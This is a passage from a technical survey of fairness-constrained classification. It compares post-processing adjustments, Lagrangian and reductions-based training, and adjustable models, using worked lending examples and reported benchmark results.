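$$(x_g,y_g)\in D_g, \qquad |x_g-x_h|\le\epsilon, \qquad |y_g-y_h|\le\epsilon \quad\text{for all groups } g \text{ and } h.$$

On a finite sample this is again a linear program. At $\epsilon=0$ the points must coincide, as in the original method, and at $\epsilon=1$ the fairness rule has no effect. A lender can trace its score's accuracy-fairness frontier, which is the best accuracy the score can reach at each size of gap, by solving the program for a series of tolerances between 0 and 1. Cruz and Hardt did this in steps of one percentage point.

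Letting the groups' true and false positive rates differ slightly can raise a lender's earnings substantially. At a cost ratio of four, the first lender earns 267 units under exact equalized odds and about 356 if each rate may differ by up to five percentage points. Group $a$ then has a false positive rate of 12.8% and a true positive rate of 76.7%, and group $b$ has 7.8% and 71.7%. In group $b$, the lender approves about 33 of the people who scored 0.5, instead of the 100 required by exact equality. The first section's fixed threshold of 0.4 for group $b$ also met this tolerance but earned only 225 units.

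Tolerance can also remove the need for randomized decisions. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, exact equality requires them, but with a tolerance of 0.05 each group's point lies on the edge of its own hull and the best rule involves no randomization.

Demographic parity allows a simpler method. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, considered two groups and two kinds of error that count equally. They showed that the most accurate classifier within a given tolerance applies one threshold to each group, and that a larger group's threshold should move less. One number $t$ is enough to set both thresholds, as Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) explain in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*. If group $a$ has the higher approval rate, the thresholds are

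$$\tfrac12 + \frac{t}{2w_a} \ \text{ for group } a, \qquad \tfrac12 - \frac{t}{2w_b} \ \text{ for group } b.$$

Suppose group $a$ makes up 75% of applicants and group $b$ makes up 25%. At $t=0.15$, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.2. Group $b$'s threshold moves three times as far because the group is a third the size, so each approval changes its approval rate three times as much. Closing the gap by one further point lowers accuracy by $t$ points. A Lagrange multiplier sets the same trade-off during training, but here the lender chooses $t$ after the model is finished.

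*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) describes how a method called FairBayes finds $t$ by binary search. If the gap is already within the tolerance at $t=0$, the method changes nothing. Otherwise it repeatedly tries a value, measures the gap, and halves the search range according to whether the gap is too large. The computing time for $n$ cases grows in proportion to $n\log n$. For 100,000 cases, the search needs about 17 passes through the scores.

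Cruz and Hardt report that solving the linear program usually takes a few seconds, which is less time than computing the model's scores for the sample. Of the three in-training methods they timed, two took between ten and a hundred times as long to fit as the plain model. The third, FairGBM, added little to the training time. With any of the three, the organization would ordinarily have to retrain for each new tolerance.

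### Models that nobody can retrain

Sometimes retraining is not feasible. Sakata and Fukuchi imagine a company that sets up a large language model to comply with current guidelines, then faces stricter ones a few months later. Retraining such a large model to change one tolerance would be far too expensive. They add that post-processing often reduces accuracy, but that the company may have no alternative.

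LinearPost is a method for such cases that Xian and Zhao (2024) presented in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*. It handles several groups and more than two classes, and it can work when the organization does not know a person's group at the time of the decision. It starts from two kinds of prediction. One is the expected loss $r(x,y)$ from giving person $x$ the decision $y$. The other is the probability $g(x,k)$ that the person belongs to category $k$. For demographic parity, the categories are the groups. For equalized odds, they are combinations of group and true outcome. LinearPost chooses the decision with the lowest value of

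$$r(x,y) + \sum_k g(x,k)\,w(y,k).$$

The weights $w$ raise or lower the model's estimated chance of error for each decision, and a linear program finds the weights that satisfy the rule at the lowest loss. Suppose two groups are equally large and group $b$'s approval rate is too low. The program might subtract 0.1 from the figure for approval in group $b$ and add 0.1 in group $a$, with each adjustment scaled by the probability that the applicant belongs to that group. For one applicant, the model puts the chance of error at 0.52 for an approval and 0.48 for a refusal, so it would ordinarily refuse. If the applicant is 80% likely to belong to group $b$, the figure for approval falls by 0.08 and rises by 0.02, to 0.46, and the applicant gets the loan. If the likelihood is only 40%, the figure rises to 0.54 and the refusal stands.

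This step needs no recorded outcomes, because LinearPost uses the model's own estimates in their place. The drawback is that a badly calibrated model can miss the target. Xian and Zhao also found that very small tolerances may not carry over to new data. They timed the step at a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points:

| Task | Groups | Classes | Cases | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
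| Reoffending | 2 | 2 | 1,847 | 0.08 s | 0.1 s |
| Income, older data | 2 | 2 | 17,095 | 0.6 s | 0.7–0.8 s |
| Income, newer data | 2 | 2 | 116,515 | 5 s | 6 s |
| Income in five bands | 5 | 5 | 116,515 | 16–18 s | 77–88 s |
| Occupation from a biography | 2 | 28 | 27,540 | 21 s | 1,456 s |

The last figure, about 24 minutes, is high because equalized odds with 28 occupations and two sexes involves 1,568 constraints. The gap between the two rules shows that the time needed for a new setting depends on both the rule the organization picks and the amount of data.

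An organization that uses LinearPost has to rerun it whenever it moves the threshold, for example to accept more people. *FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2025) avoids this for two groups by altering the scores once, so that at every threshold the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates add up to no more than a set tolerance. Staff can then move the threshold without another adjustment, but the altered scores are worse at ranking people who would repay above people who would default. Since rerunning an adjustment often takes only seconds, the main benefit is probably that the people who set the threshold don't have to involve the people who maintain the fairness rule.

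*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) applies LinearPost to closed language models, whose makers sell the outputs but keep the parameters secret. A customer cannot build a fairness constraint into the training of such a model. The researchers wrote each person's record into a prompt as text and asked multiple-choice questions about it. With the larger of their two income datasets, for instance, they asked whether the person earned more than \$50,000. They also asked for the person's race, once assuming that the income was above that level and once assuming that it was not. They combined the model's probabilities for the possible answers into one probability for each pairing of group and outcome, corrected these figures against a sample of labeled cases, and used them as input to LinearPost.

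Two of the five datasets covered income, and the others covered reoffending, occupations in biographies, and toxic comments. Three of the four language models were open (two sizes of Llama 3.1, and Gemma 3), and the fourth was OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers trained on 2,000 cases for reoffending and for the smaller income dataset, 10,000 for the larger one, and 20,000 for each of the text datasets. They ran each combination five times, and with LinearPost they tried 15 tolerances, from 0.1 points up to the full unadjusted gap. They also tested two in-training algorithms on a small classifier that took the language model's probabilities as input. The language model itself stayed fixed in every case, so the choice between adjusting and retraining applied only to what was built on top of it, where retraining takes little compute.

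With both open and closed models, the fairness algorithms generally gave better trade-offs than mixing the unadjusted classifier with one that gives everybody the same answer. For the open models, Xian and colleagues could also train fair classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses internally to represent text. The elicited probabilities gave better results than the embeddings, even though on the smaller income dataset they consist of only four numbers per person, compared with 4,096 in an embedding from the smaller Llama model.

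That advantage depended on having little data. When Xian and colleagues varied the training set for the smaller income dataset from 100 to 20,000 cases, the four probabilities worked best below 1,000 cases and then stopped improving. With more data, classifiers trained on the original table of 97 features did better, and with the largest training sets the embeddings worked best. A customer with plenty of labeled records might therefore be better off training its own model. This comparison used only the Llama models, so it is indirect evidence about closed models.

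When the researchers left out the questions about the group, the trade-offs got worse in nearly all cases. One exception was reoffending, where the elicited probabilities predicted race poorly, with an accuracy of 66% averaged over the two races, compared with 50% by chance. Another was the biographies, where the probabilities for the 28 occupations already predicted a person's sex correctly 88% of the time.

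### Better data first

Hardt and colleagues say an organization should adjust its decisions only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. A rule derived from a nearly ideal score comes close to the best result the available features permit, but even that result may be poor.

Group $c$ is an extreme case. Suppose the first lender must satisfy equalized odds across groups $a$ and $c$, and everyone in group $c$ has a score of 0.6. The lender cannot tell repayers from defaulters in group $c$, so both have the same chance of a loan under any rule it uses. Equalized odds then requires that repayers and defaulters in group $a$ also have that chance, even though the lender could tell them apart. At a cost ratio of four, lending at random loses money in both groups, so the most profitable rule is to lend to nobody. Better records on group $c$ would help both groups in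 a way that no choice of thresholds can.

Hardt and colleagues see this severity as an advantage. A lender that only maximizes profit may not find it worthwhile to learn to predict repayment in a small group, and will treat that group's good applicants badly. Under equalized odds, poor prediction for any one group, however small, reduces the profit from all of them. This gives the lender, which can improve the data, a strong reason to do so.

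However, the adjustment also hurts applicants. In the second section's example, 280 people in group A who would have repaid lost their loans. In the credit-score study, equalized odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan. How long this harm lasts depends on whether the lender improves its score or just leaves the adjustment in place.

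## The case for constraints during training

Supporters of in-training constraints think a model should be trained under the fairness rule that will later apply to its decisions. A model trained only for accuracy may fail to learn distinctions that matter under that rule, and no choice of thresholds can recover them. Lokhande, Akash and colleagues (2020), in *FairALM*, grant that adjusting a finished classifier is convenient and fast, but object that it limits the search for a fair solution. They see little reason to leave fairness out of training when an organization is building a model from scratch and knows the protected attribute.

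Their own work is on images. In one example, an ordinary network that labeled a photograph "microwaving" relied mostly on parts that reveal gender, such as the person's face. A network trained with a fairness constraint relied on the utensils and the microwave. Post-processing could have changed how often the ordinary network gave women and men this label, but the network would still have relied on faces.

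### The price of a gap

Write $\text{err}(h)$ for the error rate of a classifier $h$, and $\text{gap}_1(h), \dots, \text{gap}_m(h)$ for the $m$ gaps that a policy limits. Training with constraints means solving

$$\min_h\ \text{err}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{gap}_k(h) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, m.$$

The Lagrangian now has a separate multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ for each constraint:

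$$L(h, \lambda) = \text{err}(h) + \sum_{k=1}^m \lambda_k \left(\text{gap}_k(h) - \epsilon\right).$$

Training looks for the classifier whose maximum $L$, over all values of the multipliers, is lowest. If a classifier breaks a constraint, a large enough multiplier can make $L$ arbitrarily high. If it satisfies every constraint, $L$ is highest when all the multipliers are zero, and $L$ then equals the error rate. The solution is therefore the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraints.

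An example with one multiplier is easy to work by hand. Suppose a lender has $N$ applicants, half in group $a$ and half in group $b$, and its policy is demographic parity. Both kinds of error count equally, and group $a$ has the higher approval rate. The lender knows each applicant's ideal score $r$, the true probability of repayment. The multiplier on the gap in approval rates is 0.1.

Approving one more person in group $a$ raises that group's approval rate by $2/N$, which adds $0.2/N$ to the Lagrangian. One error adds $1/N$. The multiplier therefore charges the lender a fifth of an error for each approval in group $a$. In group $b$ it gives the lender a credit of the same size, because approvals there narrow the gap. An approval is a mistake with probability $1-r$ and a refusal is a mistake with probability $r$, so the lender should approve if

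$$(1-r) + 0.2 < r, \ \text{ that is } r > 0.6, \quad \text{in group } a,$$

$$(1-r) - 0.2 < r, \ \text{ that is } r > 0.4, \quad \text{in group } b.$$

FairBayes, the post-processing method for demographic parity, gives the same thresholds for two equal groups at $t = 0.1$. Post-processing and training minimize the same Lagrangian, but post-processing searches only rules based on the existing score and the group, while training searches every model of the chosen type, such as all decision trees of a certain size. With an ideal score, the narrower search still finds an equally good rule. If the trained model is not allowed to use the group, its search leaves out group-specific thresholds, so post-processing's search is no longer simply the narrower one.

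The wider search can help when the score is imperfect. Suppose group $a$ contains equal numbers of two kinds of applicant, of whom 70% and 55% repay. A small decision tree trained to avoid errors would approve both kinds, so separating them would not reduce its errors. If it gives them all their average score of 0.625, a threshold of 0.6 still approves everyone. A tree trained with the charge of 0.2 would separate them, because the dividing line of 60% falls between their repayment rates. It would approve only the kind with the 70% rate, lowering the Lagrangian by 0.05 errors per person. A model trained to estimate probabilities would usually separate the two kinds anyway, so this advantage should matter most for simple models.

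Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, established the link between the approaches for any number of classes. From one Lagrangian they derived the most accurate classifier within a given tolerance, then built a training method and a post-processing method that both approach it as the data grow. For demographic parity, this classifier gives person $x$ the decision $y$ with the highest value of

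$$\Pr(Y=y \mid x) + \sum_g \lambda_{y,g}\left(1 - \frac{\Pr(A=g \mid x)}{w_g}\right),$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population. The multipliers $\lambda_{y,g}$ can be negative here, because each combines the prices on a gap in either direction. In the lender's case they are 0.1 for approvals in group $a$, $-0.1$ for approvals in group $b$ and zero for refusals. The formula then gives thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 again for applicants whose group is certain. It also works if the lender can only guess the group. An applicant whose record suggests a 75% chance of belonging to group $a$ faces a threshold of 0.55.

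### The reductions algorithm

In practice nobody knows the right multipliers in advance. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known way to find them. A reduction solves one problem by repeatedly using a tool made for another. Here the tool is any standard training algorithm that accepts a different weight for each record, and it needs no information about fairness.

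Agarwal and colleagues treat the Lagrangian as a game. One player chooses the model to minimize $L$, and the other chooses the multipliers to maximize it. The constraints limit how far each group's rate can be above or below the rate for the whole population. With two groups, this makes four constraints for demographic parity and eight for equalized odds.

In each round, the model player trains the best classifier for the current multipliers. To do this, the algorithm works out what approving and refusing each person in the training data would cost, counting both errors and charges. It then labels each record with the cheaper decision and weights it by the difference in cost. With the charge and credit of 0.2 from the lender's example, the records look like this:

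| Record | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group $a$, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | Approve | 0.8 |
| Group $a$, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | Refuse | 1.2 |
| Group $b$, repaid | −0.2 | 1 | Approve | 1.2 |
| Group $b$, defaulted | 0.8 | 0 | Refuse | 0.8 |

The new classifier will be stricter with group $a$, because mistaken approvals in that group now carry more weight than mistaken refusals. If the penalty exceeded the weight of one error, even people in group $a$ who repaid would get the label "refuse". For equalized odds, the penalty depends on the person's true outcome as well as their group.

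The multiplier player then measures how far the new classifier exceeds each limit. It keeps a running total $v_k$ of the excess for each constraint, multiplied by a step size, and sets

$$\lambda_k = B\,\frac{e^{v_k}}{1 + \sum_j e^{v_j}},$$

where $B$ is a cap on the sum of the multipliers. This update is called exponentiated gradient, and the whole method often goes by that name. All totals start at zero, so under demographic parity the prices on opposite directions cancel, and the first classifier is simply the ordinary one. After that, constraints that the classifiers keep breaking become more expensive.

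The algorithm may not settle on one model over its rounds. Suppose the tolerance is 10 points and the choice is between the first section's two models, one with 10 errors per hundred cases and a gap of 20 points, the other with 12 errors and a gap of 5. If the penalty for each point of gap is below 0.133 errors, the algorithm picks the 10-error model. That model's gap exceeds the tolerance by 10 points, so the penalty rises until the algorithm switches to the 12-error model. The 12-error model's gap is 5 points below the tolerance, so the penalty falls again. Because the penalty rises twice as fast as it falls, the algorithm picks the 12-error model twice as often over many rounds.

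Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep the classifiers from all the rounds and combine them into a randomized classifier, which picks one of them at random for each applicant and uses its decision. In the example, it uses the model with a 10% error rate a third of the time and the model with a 12% error rate two thirds of the time. The average gap is exactly 10 points, and the average error rate is 11.3%, compared with 12% for the only single model within the tolerance.

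After each round, the algorithm checks how much either player could gain by changing its choice, given the average of the other's choices, and stops when neither could gain more than a set amount $\nu$. Agarwal and colleagues proved that for demographic parity with $n$ groups this takes at most $16B^2\ln(2n+1)/\nu^2$ rounds. The resulting classifier may exceed the fairness limits on the training data by up to $(1+2\nu)/B$. The bound on rounds is very loose. To keep the overshoot near one percentage point, $B$ must be around 100, and with $\nu = 0.1$ and two groups the bound is more than 20 million rounds, though the check can end the process much sooner.

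An organization that doesn't want random decisions can try a grid of multipliers, train a classifier for each and choose one of the classifiers. Demographic parity needs only a one-dimensional grid for two groups, but for four groups it needs three dimensions and equalized odds needs six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

### Experiments against post-processing

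Agarwal and colleagues compared their algorithm with the 2016 post-processing method on four datasets:

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | Earns over \$50,000 | Gender, or gender and race together |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffends | Black and white defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passes the bar exam | Black and white students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Has a prestigious occupation | Gender |

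They trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees on three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest, using demographic parity and equalized odds as the fairness criteria. They ran their algorithm with tolerances from 0.1 to 10 percentage points. For demographic parity, they also tested two pre-processing methods, one that reweights the training data and one that relabels it.

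The reductions algorithm matched or beat every alternative, within statistical uncertainty. Post-processing reduced the disparity to levels statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than the reductions algorithm at a similar disparity. The differences in error were small because most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The Dutch census data were an exception, with the largest relative increase in errors.

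The new algorithm had an advantage in the comparison because it could be run at a range of tolerances, while post-processing had to equalize the rates exactly. The linear program that lets post-processing use a range of tolerances came later. The experiments also don't show how the methods perform without group data, because Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the protected attribute in both training and testing.

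Two recent studies compared the algorithm with other kinds of method. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) proposes a way of transforming the data, but reports that exponentiated gradient and another in-training method tend to give better trade-offs than its own. It attributes this to their ability to optimize the decision boundary for accuracy and fairness together. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested models trained on synthetic records, generated to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Exponentiated gradient kept the models useful but reduced disparities less than post-processing did, and the grid-search version didn't improve fairness reliably. The advantage that Agarwal and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to synthetic training data of this kind.

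### Counting decisions with a neural network

The reductions algorithm assumes that the model player can find the best classifier in every round. With neural networks this is harder. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, studied the problem at Google for what they call rate constraints, which limit how often a classifier makes a given decision on a given set of cases. Let $p^+(D)$ and $p^-(D)$ be the shares of a dataset $D$ that the classifier accepts and refuses. A rate constraint then has the form

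$$\sum_k \alpha_k\, p^+(D_k) + \beta_k\, p^-(D_k) \le \kappa,$$

with chosen datasets $D_k$, weights $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$, and limit $\kappa$.

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all fit this form, and so do many goals unrelated to protected groups. A company that will mail a catalog to 10% of its customers can require the classifier to select 10%. This constraint doesn't require recorded outcomes, so the company can impose it on a large file of customers whose outcomes are unknown. A constraint can also set a minimum accuracy for each group instead of requiring equality. Cotter and colleagues recommend this when some groups are much harder to classify than others, because equality may then be possible only with a useless classifier.

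Neural networks learn by gradients. The training algorithm calculates how the quantity it is minimizing would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters in the direction that reduces it. The gradient of an approval rate is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to move the parameters. If an applicant scores 0.47 and the threshold is 0.5, a tiny change in the parameters may raise the score to 0.471, but the applicant is still refused and the approval rate stays the same.

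The usual remedy is to replace the count with a smooth function that changes gradually with the score. But training then limits the smooth function, whose value can be far from the actual rate. Suppose a network approves anyone whose output $f$ is at least zero, and the policy caps approvals at 20%. Of ten applicants, two have an output of 3 and eight have an output of −1, so the approval rate is exactly 20%. A common smooth version, the hinge, counts each applicant as $\max(0, 1+f)$. It puts the approval rate at 80%, so training would keep pushing scores down even though the network already meets the cap.

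The other difficulty is that the game may have no stable solution. For simple models whose errors and constraints are convex functions of the parameters, there is a single model and a set of multipliers such that neither player could do better by changing its own choice. A neural network has no such guarantee, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their decisions. Training can keep swinging between an accurate network that breaks the rule and a fairer one with more errors, like the two models in the earlier example. Cotter and colleagues observed such swings on the reoffending data. When they used the hinge throughout and kept the last network, its worst violation on the training data was 12.8 percentage points, compared with 11.5 without constraints.

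Their solution, the proxy-Lagrangian, gives the two players different quantities to optimize. The model player needs gradients, so it works with smooth versions $\tilde g_i$ of the constraints. The multiplier player only has to evaluate the constraints, so it can use the true counts $g_i$. With parameters $\theta$ and weights $\lambda_0, \dots, \lambda_m$ that sum to one, the model player minimizes

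$$\lambda_0\,\text{loss}(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\,\tilde g_i(\theta),$$

while the multiplier player maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta).$$

In the catalog-style example with ten applicants, the true count is within the limit, so the multiplier player does not raise the weight on the cap, however high the hinge is. The model player still gets a usable gradient whenever the count exceeds the limit.

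To deal with the swings, Cotter and colleagues again use a random mixture of the networks from different rounds. They give more weight to rounds in which $\lambda_0$ was high, which tend to be the rounds where the constraints held. They proved that the mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints, on average over the random draw. It is also nearly as accurate as the best single network that satisfies the smooth versions of the constraints, which are stricter. The proof assumes a procedure that can find nearly the best network in each round, but real training uses ordinary gradient steps, which aren't guaranteed to find one.

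A mixture of hundreds of networks would be awkward to store and run, but $m+1$ networks are enough for $m$ constraints. Suppose training has produced $T$ networks, and let $q_t$ be the probability of using network $t$. The mixture's error rate and its gaps are weighted averages of the networks' own, so finding the best probabilities is a linear program with $T$ unknowns. At least one best solution lies at a corner, where $T$ of the conditions hold with equality. One of these is that the probabilities sum to one, and at most $m$ are fairness constraints. At least $T-m-1$ must therefore have the form $q_t = 0$, which leaves at most $m+1$ networks in use. With one constraint, two networks are enough, as in the example where the mixture used its two models one third and two thirds of the time.

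Cotter and colleagues tested the methods on seven tasks, and the table gives results on the training data for five. Each entry shows the error rate, followed by how far the worst constraint exceeded its limit, in percentage points. Both constrained methods use the reduced mixtures.

| Task | Limits on | No constraints | Hinge for both players | Proxy-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Positive rates, 5 age groups | 9.5%, 2.0 | 9.6%, 0 | 9.4%, 0 |
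| High income | True positive rates, 4 groups | 14.2%, 8.0 | 14.3%, 0 | 14.3%, 1.8 |
| Reoffending | True positive rates, 4 groups | 30.6%, 11.5 | 37.1%, 0 | 31.3%, 0.0 |
| Matching business listings | 19 rates | 12.2%, 17.3 | 24.1%, 0 | 17.5%, 0 |
| Recognizing map searches | Accuracy, 10 regions | 30.9%, 1.9 | 31.3%, 1.8 | 29.5%, 0 |

The proxy-Lagrangian did much better than the hinge on reoffending and business listings, where the hinge's error was several points higher. The bank and income models were linear, and the other three were nonlinear. Results on new cases were less clear, partly because some limits no longer held, and Cotter and colleagues call the evidence for better practical results inconclusive.

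They also found that the best single model from the training run was never clearly worse than the mixture. This matters because randomized models like the mixture take more memory, are harder to test and debug, and may strike people as unfair even when they improve the fairness figures. For practical use, they recommend either the mixture or a simpler variant that keeps the best single model.

### Constraints or penalties

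A penalty, which adds the gap to the training objective with a fixed weight, is easier to program because the weight doesn't have to be updated during training. Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints because each limit can be understood on its own. A requirement that a classifier find 80% of the positive cases in India means the same thing whether the policy contains one such requirement or a hundred. Penalty weights can affect one another unpredictably, and no one can tell from a weight of 3 what rate to expect.

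Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that for some problems no fixed weight works. Suppose the task is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, and $\sin x$ may be at most 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87. With a penalty of fixed weight $c$, one minimizes $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. Because this function bulges upward, its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If $c$ is below 1, the result is $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the result is $x = 0$, where $\sin x$ is 0, well within the limit, but $\cos x$ rises to 1. A Lagrangian method whose multiplier adapts during the run finds $\pi/6$, if its updates are damped enough to prevent swings.

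The two-model example behaves the same way, because a fixed penalty selects one model or the other and never produces a gap of 10 points by itself.

Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to work without at least half of its parameters. Finding the right penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. They also object to penalties on political grounds, because an engineer who lowers a penalty weight loosens the fairness requirement in a way that looks like routine tuning. If the tolerance is stated instead, anyone who reads the specification can see it rise from 5 points to 8. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for goals that are only preferences, and concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

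### Deep networks since 2025

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found no algorithm proven to converge for constrained training of neural networks in general. They tested four practical algorithms on census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma. A network with two hidden layers predicted whether a person earned more than \$50,000. The groups were white and non-white people, and the network did not receive race as an input.

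Two of the algorithms use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds the square of the constraint violation to the usual terms. This pulls training toward the limit even when the multiplier is wrong, which helps damp the swings. One of them also adds a smoothing term. The switching subgradient method uses no multipliers. When the constraint nearly holds, it takes a step to reduce errors; otherwise, it takes a step to reduce the violation. Stochastic Ghost chooses each step by solving a small constrained problem on random samples of the data.

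The table shows averages over ten runs on data held back from training. The index combines the differences between groups in true and false positive rates, and is zero when equalized odds holds exactly.

| Training method | Errors | Equalized-odds index |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness measure | 20.9% | 0.155 |
| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 0.141 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.168 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 0.108 |
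| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.123 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.114 |

The smoothed augmented Lagrangian cut the index by about 30% but made 1.4 more errors per hundred cases. Error rates typically varied by one or two points between runs, so the ranking is rough. Kliachkin and colleagues also constrained the average loss in each group, a smooth measure of how wrong the predictions are, rather than the rates themselves. Any improvement in the index was therefore a side effect, and the experiment does not show how well these algorithms would enforce equalized odds directly.

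In another test, on Virginia records with five groups defined by marital status, a fixed penalty did about as well as the constrained methods, but it needed more preparation because the results depended heavily on the penalty weight.

*AL-CoLe* (2025) reports that the final network from training with an augmented Lagrangian was about as accurate and as fair as a randomized mixture of networks trained with an ordinary Lagrangian. The constraint in that test required predictions to stay much the same when a person's protected features change. If this also holds for rate constraints, organizations could use a single network instead of drawing models at random.

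*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) extends Lagrangian training from upper limits to exact targets, such as a set rate of positive predictions for each group. The theory requires a sufficiently flexible model and stronger assumptions than the theory for upper limits does.

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes an alternative to Lagrange multipliers, a final network layer that replaces the raw predictions for a batch of people with the closest set that meets the fairness rule. In one version, the average predictions for two groups may differ by at most 0.05. The rest of the network learns with this correction in place. The layer gave better accuracy than Lagrangian training in the reported tests, so Lagrange multipliers may not remain the standard way to build a fairness rule into a deep network.

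### No group data, and several goals at once

Besides accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues claim two practical advantages over the 2016 post-processing method. One is that the organization needs group membership only during training, to calculate the charges. The finished classifier can work from the other features alone, as the Oklahoma network did, so a lender would not have to ask new applicants for their race. Some newer post-processing methods, including LinearPost and the one by Zhang and colleagues, can also do this.

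The other advantage is that one training run can cover a range of goals. In Google's business-listings task, the classifier had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same business. Cotter and colleagues required it to find at least 95% of the true matches in each of 16 countries, as well as among chains and among independent businesses. Its accuracy on independents also had to be no more than 10 points below its accuracy on chains. On the training data, the proxy-Lagrangian method met all 19 requirements, though the error rate rose from 12.2% to 17.5%.

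Constraints can also help a model learn from data of different quality. In another Google task, deciding whether search results were worth showing, Cotter and colleagues had about 100,000 cases with unreliable labels and 1,814 that experts had labeled carefully. A network trained on the large set misclassified 36% of the expert cases, above the target of 33%. One trained only on the expert cases met the target but misclassified 39% of held-out cases from the large set. With the target as a constraint, the proxy-Lagrangian mixture met it on the expert cases used in training and misclassified 35.6% of the held-out cases from the large set, only slightly more than the 35.4% for the network trained on that set without constraints.

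Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become empty if the fairness rules contradict one another, as exact demographic parity and exact equalized odds do for any useful classifier when base rates differ. If each rule allows some deviation, a classifier may be able to satisfy both. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extended the reductions algorithm to enforce several rules together and to handle more than two classes. They tested it on ten datasets against six other methods and report fairness improvements, the largest being 92%. They also suggest following constrained training with post-processing to improve fairness further.

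## The case for training a model that can be adjusted later

Some researchers think an organization should train a model that adjusts well to settings nobody has chosen yet. The organization would then not have to choose between adjusting a finished model and training a new one for each fairness rule. Sakata and Fukuchi call this goal post-hoc controllability. Under their strict standard, changing the trade-off between fairness and accuracy should take no more computing than running the data through the model once. Some of the methods below do not meet that standard, and the methods differ in how much the organization must decide before training.

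### Constrain loosely, then correct

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, combined the two approaches for equalized odds. They had found cases where the 2016 correction makes a good model useless, and concluded that training has to take the rule into account. Their procedure splits the records in half. On the first half, it trains the most accurate classifier whose gaps in true and false positive rates stay below a small tolerance. On the second, it applies the 2016 correction to that classifier to shrink the remaining gaps.

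The loose constraint limits how much error the correction can add. Woodworth and colleagues proved that if neither gap exceeds $\alpha$, correcting the classifier to exact equalized odds adds at most $\alpha$ to its error rate. This is because the correction can move both groups to the higher of their two false positive rates and the lower of their two true positive rates, which makes no rate worse by more than $\alpha$. Randomized decisions can do this whenever that point lies above the diagonal of the graph. If it lies below the diagonal, a purely random rule does at least as well. The lender in the second section had true positive rates 20 points apart, so the bound allowed 20 extra errors per hundred, although the correction actually added about four. If training had first narrowed both gaps to two points, the correction could have added at most two.

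A classifier that meets the tolerance on its training records may exceed it on new people, so training alone isn't enough. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the excess can grow with the complexity of the models considered in training. The correction sets only four probabilities, so it has little room to fit chance patterns in the sample. The number of records needed to keep the final gap within a given size therefore depends on how common the rarest combination of group and outcome is, such as repayers in a small minority, rather than on the model's complexity.

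The lender can repeat the correction as new records arrive, without retraining. But it must choose equalized odds and the groups before training, and it must know each applicant's group when it decides.

Computation is a bigger obstacle, because finding the best classifier under the constraint is intractable for almost any interesting type of model. For linear models, Woodworth and colleagues proved that even solving the problem approximately takes exponential time in the worst case, assuming that certain random logic formulas are hard to refute. An organization could use the reductions algorithm for the first step instead, but the accuracy guarantee would then depend on how well that algorithm solved the problem.

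They also proposed a weaker rule for linear models, called equalized correlations:

$$\text{Cov}(R,A)\,\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Cov}(R,Y)\,\text{Cov}(Y,A).$$

One fairness rule allows the score $R$ to vary with the group $A$ only as far as their relationships with the outcome $Y$ explain. Under squared loss, one can calculate the best linear score that meets this rule from the best unconstrained linear score and the group. Correcting the score after training therefore achieves the same loss as training under the constraint.

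### One network for every trade-off

Training with a fairness penalty normally requires someone to choose the penalty's weight $\lambda$ in advance. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, make the weight an input to the network instead. They adapted a general technique called You Only Train Once, or YOTO, which Dosovitskiy and Djolonga introduced in 2020. During training, the algorithm keeps drawing random values of $\lambda$ and adjusts the network $h$ to reduce

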